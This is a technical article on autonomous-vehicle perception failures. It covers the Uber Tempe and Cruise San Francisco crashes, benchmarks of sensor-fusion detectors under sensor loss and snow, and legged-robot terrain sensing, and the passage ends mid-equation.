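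The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires the driving system to detect when conditions no longer fit its operational design domain and to respond safely. If that domain includes a limit on water depth, the requirement raises the same measurement problem as in San Antonio.

### Waymo's crash record

Despite these incidents, Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure Rivers cites. Claims Journal reports that the company also says its cars greatly reduce crashes that cause injuries, but gives no number.

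The 95% figure comes from Waymo and depends on which human drivers its cars are compared with. Choosing comparable drivers is difficult because crash rates vary by city, type of road and weather. When Waymo withdraws its cars before a storm, they avoid some of the most dangerous miles, which some people still drive, so the comparison will favour Waymo unless it accounts for the weather. Withdrawing the cars protects passengers, but it does not show that the cars drive better in a storm.

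The figure also does not measure the risk that led to the freeway ban. A car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone does not raise the number of serious crashes, no matter how close it comes to a worker. Even a dangerous weakness in rare situations would have little effect on an average over all the miles the fleet drives.

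## Two collisions in which sensor data was recorded but misread: Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023

Waymo has published little about what its cars measured at the flooded road and the closed lanes. The records of two earlier collisions are much fuller. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco and dragged her 20 feet (6 m). In both cases, the errors arose in the software that interpreted the sensor data. Each car detected the woman more than five seconds before hitting her. Investigators found no broken sensor in either car, and neither car's view was impaired the way glare or fog impairs a camera's.

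### From raw data to a decision

Driving software typically goes through four steps before it plans a movement. Detection picks out a cluster of lidar points or a patch of an image as an object. Classification gives the object a type, such as vehicle, bicycle or pedestrian. Tracking links successive detections of the same object, which produces a history of its positions and an estimate of its velocity. Prediction uses the type and the history to estimate where the object will be over the next few seconds. The planner then looks for a path that avoids those places.

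An error in one step affects the steps after it. An object that the software fails to detect gets no type, history or predicted path. If the software assigns an object the wrong type, it makes wrong assumptions about how the object will move, since vehicles usually follow a lane and pedestrians often cross it. If the tracker fails to link two detections of the same object, the software treats the second as a new object with no history. In each case, the planner receives a wrong predicted path or none at all.

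A simple calculation shows why the history matters. Suppose each measured position has a standard deviation of 0.1 m, and the software calculates speed from two positions measured T seconds apart:

standard deviation of the speed = √2 × 0.1 / T

The error in the estimated speed is 1.4 m/s after a tenth of a second of tracking, which is about walking speed, and falls to 0.14 m/s after a full second. Software that has just started a new track therefore cannot reliably distinguish a walking person from a stationary one.

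### Tempe: a new object with every change of type

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the Tempe crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, the car was driving itself at about 44 mph on a dry, lit road, with an operator in the driver's seat. The pedestrian, a woman, was crossing from the left, away from any crosswalk. Radar detected her first, when she was about 350 feet (107 m) ahead. From 5.2 seconds before impact, the system used lidar data to classify what type of object she was.

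| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Type assigned | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
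| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted each object's path from its previous positions and a goal that depended on its type. It gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along the lane. An object of type "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way.

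Whenever the software changed the object's type, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. At 4.2 seconds before impact, it reclassified the woman as a vehicle and, with no earlier positions to use, predicted that she would stay where she was. By 3.9 seconds, it had a few new positions, which it combined with the goal it assumed for a vehicle to predict a path along the left lane. Then the type changed again and the process started over. She was walking steadily across the road, but until the last 1.5 seconds the software always predicted that she would either stay still or move along another lane.

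Uber's software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a pedestrian's measured velocity, but only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and their operators told investigators that they encountered people crossing outside crosswalks.

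A correct prediction as late as 2.5 seconds before impact could still have prevented the crash. At that point, the car was roughly 47 m away and needed about 42 m to stop within the braking limits Uber had set.

### The one-second wait before braking

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the planner chose a path around the woman on her right. At 1.2 seconds, the software predicted that she would be fully in the car's lane, so this path would no longer avoid her. The situation now met Uber's definition of an emergency, in which avoiding a collision required either braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³.

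Uber had programmed the car to delay braking for one second in an emergency because the company worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During that second, the software could check whether the hazard was real, or the operator could take over. But the car did not alert the operator when the second began.

The wait ended 0.2 seconds before impact. By then, braking within the limits could not have prevented the collision, and Uber had not programmed the car to brake hard merely to reduce the force of an impact. Instead, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

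Braking within Uber's limits 1.2 seconds before impact would have slowed the car but not stopped it in time. By a rough calculation, the car would have hit her at about 30 mph if its braking had increased at the permitted 5 m/s³, or at about 22 mph with the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber adopted later.

The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. In 20 simulated versions of the crash, Volvo found that its system would have avoided the woman in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so they probably overstate how well the system would have performed. But when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a standard XC90 towards a dummy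 pushing a bicycle on a test track, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

### The operator and the company

The operator was expected to intervene if the automated system failed. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for about a third of the time the car was moving, including from six seconds to one second before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the collision and braked after it.

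The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It found that an attentive operator would likely have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. In a test at the site four days after the crash, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 m) away.

The investigators also held Uber responsible. People who supervise automation that rarely fails tend to stop paying attention, and the company had done little about this known risk. In autumn 2017, it reduced the crew of each car from two operators to one. It filmed the operators but rarely checked the recordings, and it had no safety division.

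The software's errors and the operator's distraction were both necessary for the crash to happen as it did. Uber had accepted that its software would misjudge some situations and relied on the operator to correct it, so the operator's distraction removed the only remaining protection.

### San Francisco: a pedestrian lost from tracking

Cruise's robotaxi had no operator on board. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical annex by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Philip Koopman, who criticized Waymo's quick fixes, combined their timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024).

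At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, the empty robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing ahead of them against the pedestrian signal. She had crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The table gives times relative to the moment the robotaxi hit her.

| Seconds | What happened | What the software estimated or did |
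|---|---|---|
| −4.8 | The woman is in the Nissan's lane | Predicts paths for her and the Nissan that are consistent with a collision |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | Predicts that neither will enter the robotaxi's lane |
| −2.0 to −0.3 | The Nissan carries her forward, and she falls into the robotaxi's lane | Classifies and tracks her only intermittently |
| −0.25 | She is lying in front of the robotaxi | Detects occupied space, then brakes and steers right |
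| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph | Registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops with her underneath | Looks for a better place to stop |
| 1.83 | The robotaxi moves off and drags her | Pulls over |
| 5.8 | Her body holds back the car | Registers a fault from the wheel speeds and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi stops for good | |

The first error was in prediction. The software compared the predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan with the robotaxi's planned path, but not with each other. It therefore could not predict that a collision between them in the next lane would throw the woman into the robotaxi's lane.

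The robotaxi had also sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane. The software correctly predicted that she would clear the lane before the car arrived, but the extra speed left less time to respond when she came back. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

The tracker lost her after the Nissan hit her. She was tumbling over its hood and roof, so neither her shape nor her motion was typical of a pedestrian. The camera recorded the impact, and the lidar still returned data from her. Cruise's published copy of the annex blacks out most of the detail on why tracking failed.

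Cruise's rule for unknown objects was safer than Uber's. Cruise's software treated an unclassified object in the car's way as a possible person, so it braked for "occupied space" without identifying what was there. But it braked so late that the car lost only 0.5 mph before impact.

How late is disputed. Exponent calculated that a brake command 0.78 seconds before impact, just as the woman landed in the lane, would have avoided her. That is hard to reconcile with its conclusion that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's collision more than two seconds earlier. Exponent's comparison with human drivers is more convincing. It estimates that drivers need 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect, so most would also have hit her if they had reacted only when she landed.

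### Pulling over with a person underneath

The injuries from the dragging had a different cause. After a serious frontal impact, Cruise's software made the car do an emergency stop and stay where it was. After a less serious collision, such as a side impact, it made the car pull over out of traffic. The software determined which side of the car had been hit from the object's position just before contact.

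By then, the car's body was hiding most of the woman from the lidars that supplied this information. Only one leg was visible, bent up and out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and chose to pull over.

The car would not have moved without a second error. It was already in the outermost lane, where a car that is pulling over is supposed to stop. But Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the position and the car drove on a twentieth of a second after stopping. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over.

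Several sensors recorded evidence that someone was under the car. A wide-angle camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. The anti-lock brakes activated when the front wheel ran over her. Two seconds after the car set off again, the traction control activated because her body was resisting the car's motion.

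No part of the software combined these signals to detect that a person was trapped. A program that monitored the car for mechanical faults detected that the left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the other three, and it slowed the car to a halt. The car travelled 20 feet before stopping, though the manoeuvre could have continued for up to 100 feet.

Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in traffic, provided the space around and beneath the car is clear. Engineers call the resulting stop a minimal risk condition, but Koopman notes that the term means only a stable stop, not necessarily the lowest possible risk. If dragging a person is 1,000 times as harmful as blocking a lane, the car should stay put whenever the probability that someone is underneath exceeds about 0.1%. This car had tracked a pedestrian into a collision a few feet away, lost her, and then hit an object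 it could not identify. Any reasonable estimate of the probability that she was underneath would have been far above 0.1%.

Classification errors, which were so damaging in Tempe, made no difference at this stage in San Francisco. Cruise's software treated every collision with anything other than a vehicle or large object as a collision with a person, so Exponent ruled out the intermittent classification of the pedestrian as a cause of the dragging. The error was in the estimate of her position. Exponent also found no hardware failure or software fault, so this is the kind of hazard that ISO 21448 covers.

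### What the companies changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two operators in each car. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its type changed, and it allowed for the possibility that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk. Uber also removed the one-second wait, let the car brake hard to reduce an impact, and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

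In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted her path and braked in time. This shows that the sensor data was good enough to avoid this crash. It is weaker evidence about other cases, because Uber's engineers already knew which situation the software had to handle.

Cruise initially kept its fleet running. Its managers showed or tried to show officials a video that included the dragging, but did not point it out. Poor internet connections interrupted some of the showings. California's DMV suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. The chief executive later resigned and the company dismissed nine other executives, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

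On 7 November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) says that with an updated collision detection system, the car would have remained stationary after the impact. The company estimated that without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. At that rate, a fleet driving a million miles a week would have one every 10 to 100 weeks, although Cruise's managers had called the accident an extremely rare "edge case".

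The recall addressed how the cars responded to a collision, but it described no change to how the software tracked people or predicted collisions between other road users. Objects very close to the car remained a problem. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* describes cars that braked unexpectedly when other road users followed closely, in some cases because the sensors were less precise at such short range.

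### Keeping track of people out of view

Uber's fix preserves the history of an object that the sensors still detect. A person who has disappeared from view is a harder problem, because the software needs a rule for how long to treat the person as still there. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, Koopman (2024) recommends that developers find a way to account for people the tracker has lost. He also suggests that a car should slow down when it predicts a collision nearby, even if it cannot predict where anyone will land.

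One way to account for a lost person is to calculate the probability that he or she is still there. Suppose the software puts it at 95%, and the sensors detect a person in open view 90% of the time. After one reading without a detection, the probability becomes:

(0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05) = 0.66

After three such readings in a row, the probability is about 2%, if the misses are independent. But if the car's own body hides the place where the person would be, the sensors would detect nothing there whether or not the person was present. The missing detections then carry no information, so the probability stays at 95% no matter how many readings follow. The software needs a model of what each sensor can observe so that it does not mistake a hidden space for an empty one.

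Waymo's November 2026 update dealt with a related case, a traffic officer hidden from view. If someone may be under the car, waiting for the sensors to detect them again may achieve nothing. Koopman advises that after a collision that may have injured someone, the car should stay where it is until a human has checked the scene.

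## Object detectors that fail when one of two sensors is lost

Uber's and Cruise's cars misread data from working sensors. Sensors can also fail outright, and systems use several partly so that the others can take over. But when researchers switched off the lidar in seven detectors that combine lidar and camera data, the detectors found almost nothing, although every camera still worked.

### The arithmetic of redundancy

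Suppose a car has two sensors, each with a probability of 0.001 of failing during a trip. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

That is one trip in a million. Now suppose that 5% of each sensor's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a faulty power supply:

shared cause: 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005

separate causes: (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0000009

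The total probability of joint failure is about 0.000051, roughly fifty times as high as before. Nearly all of that risk now comes from the shared cause, so a third sensor on the same power supply would barely reduce it. Cutting the shared portion from 5% to 1% would make joint failure almost five times less likely.

The calculation also assumes that the software can work with whichever sensor is left. If it can't work without lidar, it fails on one trip in a thousand, however reliable the cameras are. If it needs both sensors, it fails on about two trips in a thousand, which is more often than if the car had a single sensor and software designed for it.

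Even working sensors tend to miss the same objects. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only and a lidar-only detector on the same scenes, with 187,544 labelled objects. The camera detector missed 53.6% of the objects and the lidar detector missed 39.8%. If the misses were independent, both detectors would have missed about 21% of the objects, but both missed 31.2%. Distance is one shared cause, since the proportion that both missed rose from 5.2% within 10 m to 58.3% beyond 50 m. Joint misses were also more common than independence predicts within each range of distances, so distance is not the only shared cause.

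The sensors still complemented each other. The camera detector found some objects that the lidar detector missed (8.6% of all objects), and the lidar detector found others that the camera detector missed (22.4%). Detectors that use both sensors are meant to find all of these objects.

### How a fused detector works

A fused detector takes in camera images and lidar points and outputs a box and a type, such as car or pedestrian, for each object. Each sensor's data first goes through its own neural network, which converts it into features, lists of numbers that describe what is present at each location. An image and a cloud of points have different layouts, so many detectors project both sets of features onto one grid of the scene viewed from above.

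This is easy for lidar because every point has a measured position. For the camera, a network has to estimate how far away the things shown in each part of the image are. If it gives a 70% probability to 20 m and 30% to 25 m, the software multiplies the features by 0.7 for the grid cell at 20 m and by 0.3 for the cell at 25 m. BEVFusion, a well-established design that Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) describe in *SB-BEVFUSION*, then joins the camera and lidar features of each cell into one longer list. Further network layers produce the boxes from the joined grid.

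Researchers usually score detectors by mean average precision (mAP). Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that match real objects, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. The detector gives each box a confidence score, and accepting less confident boxes raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off by averaging precision over different levels of recall. Suppose a scene contains two cars and the detector's three boxes, from most to least confident, are right, wrong and right. Precision is 1 when the detector finds the first car and 2/3 when it finds the second, so the average precision is about 0.83.

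The mAP is the mean of the average precision over all object types, given here on a scale from 0 to 100. It does not measure safety directly, because missing a pedestrian 5 m ahead lowers it no more than missing one 45 m away.

### Seven detectors without lidar

Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, tested seven fused detectors on nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 short driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. Each recording car had six cameras, which together covered 360 degrees, and a 32-beam lidar. The table gives each detector's mAP with undamaged data, with all six cameras blank, with lidar data from only a 120-degree sector, and with no lidar data.

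| Detector | Undamaged | No cameras | Lidar in 120° only | No lidar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 66.8 | 61.1 | 20.1 | 0.1 |
| BEVFusion (MIT version) | 66.9 | 56.2 | 20.2 | 0.0 |
| BEVFusion (AD version) | 68.1 | 57.3 | 21.1 | 0.0 |
| DeepInteraction | 68.8 | 59.9 | 21.4 | 0.0 |
| GraphBEV | 68.9 | 59.2 | 20.9 | 0.0 |
| UniTR | 70.2 | 62.4 | 21.7 | 0.1 |
| SparseFusion | 70.9 | 57.8 | 23.8 | 0.0 |

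A camera-only detector scored 32.6 on the same data, so the images contained plenty of usable information. The fused detectors used almost none of it once the lidar was gone. When the lidar covered only a third of the circle, they kept 30% to 34% of the score they got with intact sensors, roughly what they would get by detecting objects only in that third.

Essl and colleagues got a similar result with their own copy of BEVFusion, which scored 1.1 with cameras alone. These research models were not trained for the loss of a sensor, so the results do not show how a commercial robotaxi would respond.

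### Why the working cameras go unused

One cause is that a single sensor dominates training. Training adjusts a network to reduce its errors on a set of examples. If every example includes lidar data, which locates most objects accurately, learning to locate them from images alone would reduce those errors very little.

A much simpler system shows the effect. Suppose software estimates the distance to a car as a weighted sum of a camera estimate with a standard deviation of 1 m and a lidar estimate with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. As in the Kalman filter, the most accurate weights depend on the variances, and here they are about 0.01 for the camera and 0.99 for the lidar. If the lidar fails and its input becomes zero, a car 20 m away produces:

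0.01 × 20 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.2 m

The camera estimate alone would have been accurate to within about a metre. But a network that has always had both inputs has not learned to skip a missing reading, as a Kalman filter can.

The second cause is that BEVFusion's later layers process the camera and lidar features together. During training, the lidar features always held ordinary values. When they are empty, the layers receive combinations unlike any in their training, so their output can be wrong even though the camera features are intact.

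Some detectors also rely on lidar to interpret the images. TransFusion, for example, relies on it to select which parts of the images to use. Zhang and colleagues built a detector with two ways of projecting image features onto the grid, one guided by lidar and one using images alone. Without lidar data, the finished detector scored 0.0 when they forced it to use the guided projection and 31.6 on the same images when they forced it to use the image-only projection. The difference came from how the software processed the images.

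### Dropout, separate pathways and routing

The simplest remedy is modality dropout, which withholds one sensor's data at random during training. Zhang and colleagues trained the MIT version of BEVFusion with both sensors in half of the examples, only cameras in a quarter and only lidar in a quarter. Its score without lidar rose from 0.0 to 12.1, but its score without cameras fell from 56.2 to 44.1, and its score on undamaged data fell from 66.9 to 56.1. A likely reason is that the same layers had to handle three kinds of input.

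The loss of accuracy depends on the detector's design. Essl and colleagues averaged the camera and lidar features instead of joining them, and passed one set on unchanged when the other was missing. They started from a trained detector and kept its early networks fixed. Their version scored 20.0 with cameras alone and 64.5 with lidar alone, and its score with both sensors rose from 66.9 to 67.4. *MambaFusion* (2026), a detector trained with a dropout probability of 0.15, keeps 67% of its mAP without lidar and 85% without cameras.

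Zhang and colleagues combined dropout with separate pathways and learned routing in a detector called Grace-BEV. They first trained the camera-only pathway to detect objects. They then froze the pathways and used dropout while training the parts that combine them. Finally, they trained the whole detector in small steps.

The router is a small network that receives the average and maximum values of the lidar features. From these it calculates a number α between 0 and 1, which mixes the two versions of the image features:

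image features = α × lidar-guided version + (1 − α) × camera-only version

A second component, the gate, multiplies each lidar and image feature by its own number between 0 and 1, so it can suppress corrupted features before the later layers process them. The table shows the effect on the MIT version of BEVFusion.

| Version | Undamaged | No cameras | No lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.9 | 56.2 | 0.0 |
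| Dropout only | 56.1 | 44.1 | 12.1 |
| Dropout and gate | 67.5 | 57.8 | 15.5 |
| Dropout and router | 67.2 | 56.0 | 28.5 |
| Dropout, router and gate | 68.3 | 63.6 | 32.8 |

Across three detectors, the full system scored 32.8 to 34.7 without lidar and gained 0.4 to 1.4 points on undamaged data. It added only 0.05 milliseconds of computing time per frame on the one detector where the researchers measured this. The training schedule was essential, because when the researchers trained all the parts at once, the system scored 41.6 on undamaged data but 4.8 without lidar.

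The score without lidar is close to the camera-only detector's 32.6, so the remedy recovers roughly what the cameras can provide. If lidar fails completely, engineers could get a similar result by switching to a separate camera-only detector, since a car can easily detect when no lidar data arrive. Routing is more useful when some lidar data remain. With four of the 32 beams left, the camera-only pathway scored 32.6, a fixed rule based on the density of lidar points scored 45.3, and the router scored 46.9.

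The benefit of learned routing under complete lidar loss is less certain than it appears from the table, because one of the paper's results is hard to explain. The average α fell only from 0.81 with undamaged data to about 0.49 without lidar. An empty point cloud should give the router the same input every time, so α should stay near 0.49, and fixing it at 0.5 should make little difference. Yet without lidar, the fixed value scored 24.1, compared with 32.8 for the router.

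Other designs do better when lidar is lost. In the same comparison, CMT, MoME and MEFormer, which combine sensor data through attention instead of a joined grid, scored 37.8 to 41.0. They have about twice as many parameters as the modified BEVFusion.

### When snow degrades both sensors

Separate pathways help only if at least one sensor still provides usable data. Zhang and colleagues also simulated five levels of snow, which blurred the images, removed and shifted lidar points, and added false ones. At the heaviest level, none of the twelve detectors, including the three with Grace-BEV, scored above 2.6. The snow degraded both sensors' data at once, a common-cause failure, so the router had no good pathway to use.

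At the second-heaviest level, a camera-only detector scored 0.0 and a lidar-only detector scored 11.9. Seven fused detectors without Grace-BEV scored 6.4 to 7.6, although they had scored far higher than the lidar-only detector on undamaged data. Adding nearly useless images had apparently made the results worse. With Grace-BEV, the fused detectors scored 12.1 to 12.8.

Mohan (2026), in *Perception Beyond the Visible*, describes the same problem in a related task, labeling everything in a 3D scene. Fusing data from a corrupted sensor with data from a working one can give worse results than using the working one alone. Sensor failures and calibration errors lowered the scores of leading methods by 5 to 16 points. His own method estimates how uncertain the image features are and gives less weight to the more uncertain ones. Its score fell 1.2 points under sensor failure, compared with about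 5 for a leading alternative.

### Camera and radar: the camera dominates

When designers pair cameras with radar, the camera dominates, so dominance by one sensor is not unique to lidar. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested two object detectors, RADIANT and CRN, and three programs that estimate the distance to every point in an image. They damaged one sensor's data at a time. For the camera, they simulated several kinds of blur and an extra lens in front of it. For radar, they changed the measured distances, removed points or added false ones.

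| Damage | RADIANT mAP | CRN mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest Gaussian blur of the camera images | 36.3 → 27.2 | 47.3 → 35.3 |
| Radar distances wrong by 200% | 38.0 → 36.5 | 57.5 → 53.0 |
| 70% of radar points removed | 38.0 → 37.0 | 57.5 → 55.9 |
| False radar points equal to 50% of the real ones | 38.0 → 37.2 | 57.5 → 53.7 |

Blur lowered both detectors' scores by about 25%, while the radar damage lowered them by at most 8%. The percentages are a better guide than the point drops because the starting scores differ between the camera and radar tests, which the paper does not explain. The contrast was larger for the distance programs. The average error of one, Cam&mmWave, grew about fivefold under the strongest Gaussian blur but only 13% when the radar distances were wrong by 200%.

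The camera figures may understate the problem because the researchers altered only the front camera's images. Under most of the strongest camera attacks, RADIANT scored about 27 and CRN about 35, regardless of the type of distortion. A plausible reason is that the detectors missed nearly everything in the front view but still detected objects in the other cameras' images. If so, the undamaged radar did little to make up for the loss of the front camera.

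Zhou and colleagues explain that radar produces few points, and that these detectors commonly find possible objects in the images first, then keep only the radar points that match them. This filters out false radar points but prevents radar from revealing an object that the camera has missed. Adding radar to a camera-only car such as a Tesla would therefore do little against glare if the software combined the sensors this way. The tests don't cover a total loss of radar, but removing 70% of the points had only a small effect, which suggests that losing all of them would not affect these detectors much either.

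The researchers suggest checking the sensors against each other while the car drives. One check divides the difference between the camera's and the radar's distance estimates by their combined uncertainty:

disagreement = |camera distance − radar distance| / (camera uncertainty + radar uncertainty)

If the camera gives 60 m with an uncertainty of 4 m and the radar gives 30 m with an uncertainty of 1 m, the result is 6, so at least one of them is probably wrong. The check does not show which one. To find out which, Zhou and colleagues propose comparing both readings with a prediction from earlier frames, but they have not tested the idea.

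### Other repairs from 2026

Grace-BEV's router calculates one α for the whole scene, but mud may cover only part of a lens. *SARFusion* (2026) instead chooses between camera, lidar and fused branches for each possible object. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates reliability for each small area of the camera and lidar data. The researchers train the system on data they have damaged themselves, so they know exactly which areas are unreliable and by how much.

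Tao and colleagues also tested complete driving in a simulator, where a missed object can cause a crash. Their driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that falls with each infraction.

| Damaged sensor | TransFuser, a standard fused system | Tao and colleagues' system |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 32.1 | 42.6 |
| Lidar | 36.4 | 44.9 |
| Both | 24.5 | 38.2 |

The scores had standard deviations of 5 to 7 points over three runs, so the exact size of the gains is uncertain. The test faults came from the same catalogue as the training faults, though with different random settings and some greater severities, so an unfamiliar fault might be harder to recognise. The system's estimate of camera unreliability rose by only 10% when the colours shifted, but more than 37-fold when the camera signal failed completely.

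Another approach leaves an existing detector unchanged and adds a small network that corrects its features. *Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly and colleagues, 2026) places such networks just before the detector combines the sensors' features. Simulated snow had cut one detector's average precision for cars from 85.9 to 34.6, and the correction raised it to 54.7. When another detector had no lidar data, the correction left its mean average precision almost unchanged, moving it from 42.4 to 42.1. The correction can recover information from corrupted data, but not when the data are missing.

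In *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection*, Dong, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) make the correction after the detector combines the features. They report a gain of 4.4 points of mAP in low light but only 1.2% when camera images are missing. Engineers could add either method to a detector already in use without retraining it.

### Simulated snow and real snow

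Most of these results come from corruption benchmarks, in which researchers use software to damage recorded data. The method is inexpensive and repeatable, and it lets them compare the same scene with and without the damage. It is also fairly realistic for a dead sensor, since a lidar that has lost power provides no points whether the failure is real or simulated, but weather is much harder to imitate.

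The near-zero scores in the heaviest snow depend heavily on how the researchers simulated it. The MIT version of BEVFusion averages 28.8 over Zhang and colleagues' five levels of snow, but 62.8 over five levels of snow on the same dataset in published results that Thai and colleagues cite.

In real snow, detection can even improve as the snow gets heavier. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (Yang and Bos, 2026) tested five lidar-only detectors on recordings from snowy roads in Michigan and Canada. The detectors found cars more accurately in recordings where more lidar points came from falling snow. The flakes themselves made detection worse, since removing their points from the Michigan data improved average precision by 6.7% on average. But cars in heavier snow also returned more lidar points, which made them easier to detect.

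The researchers attribute this mainly to snow lying on the cars. The snow makes a car slightly larger and scatters light in all directions, whereas smooth paint can deflect a slanting pulse away from the sensor. Simulators usually add snowflakes to the air without putting snow on the cars.

Yang and Bos compared different cars in light and heavy snow, so the scenes may explain some of the difference. They also did not test cameras or the detection of pedestrians, who are smaller and may not collect snow in the same way. Their results therefore do not show that snow makes driving software safer. An earlier study they cite found that heavy snow cut vehicle detection by up to 50% in real recordings, although it mixed data from several types of lidar.

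Real recordings of bad weather are scarce. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) relies mainly on simulated weather, with a check on 442 samples of real fog. *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) found that training detectors on simulated snow improved detection in real snow, especially when the training data also included real recordings, but that real snow data remained the most valuable.

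## Legged robots that learn when to distrust what they see

Snow on the ground hides the surface that a legged robot has to stand on. Unlike a car's object detector, the robot can use its feet to check what its cameras and lidar report. Proprioception, a robot's sensing of its own joints, forces and motion, shows whether a foot has landed where the terrain readings placed the ground. Researchers have trained controllers that use this check to set how much weight the terrain readings get. This works well on stairs and slopes, but at a gap or a cliff edge the correction comes too late.

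### Ground that depth sensors get wrong

Many walking robots convert lidar or depth-camera readings into a height map, a grid of ground heights. The controller uses the map to choose where to put each foot and how high to lift it. The map is misleading wherever the sensor measures something other than the surface that will carry the robot's weight.

Tall grass reflects light from its blades, so it appears in the map as a solid obstacle. In *Seeing Through the Grass* (2023), the route planner could not find a way through a meadow using unfiltered depth data. A neural network that estimated the supporting surface under the grass solved the problem. Deep snow also reflects light from its surface, which makes the ground appear higher than it is. Water and shiny floors can deflect the light, leaving a hole or a false depth in the map.

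The map can also be wrong when every measurement is right. Software builds the map by combining readings from different moments using the robot's estimate of its own position, and that estimate drifts. Suppose a robot is walking down stairs with steps 15 cm high, and drift has moved the mapped edge of a step 5 cm too far forward. A foot aimed 3 cm short of the mapped edge comes down 2 cm past the real edge and drops to the step below. *Now You See That* (2026) notes that such errors cause misplaced feet and falls in two-legged robots, which are less stable than four-legged ones.

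A "blind" controller, which uses only proprioception, avoids all these errors. But it can adapt to an obstacle only after touching it, so it must walk slowly or risk tripping. *LoComposition* (2026) trained a four-legged robot without terrain sensing to save energy. The robot learned to hold one leg far out in front to feel for the ground, a gait the paper calls unsuitable for deployment. With a height map, the robot lifted its feet 2.3 cm on flat ground and 5.7 cm on uneven ground, so it used extra energy only where it needed to.

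### A teacher with perfect information and a student without it

In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022), Miki, Lee and colleagues combined both kinds of sensing in a controller for the four-legged robot ANYmal. They trained two policies in simulation, one after the other.

The first policy, the teacher, learned by trial and error. It received the exact height of the ground around each foot and quantities that a real robot cannot measure directly, such as friction and outside forces on the body. The second policy, the student, received only proprioception and deliberately corrupted height readings. It learned to imitate the teacher's actions and to reconstruct the true terrain from its internal state. Because the height readings were sometimes accurate and sometimes false, the student could not imitate the teacher well by always using them or always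 ignoring them. Training therefore pushed the student to estimate from touch and recent history how reliable they were.

The student first converts the height readings into a list of features, e. It then computes its belief b, a list of numbers that represents the terrain and the robot's situation:

(b′, h_new) = RNN(p, e, h_old)

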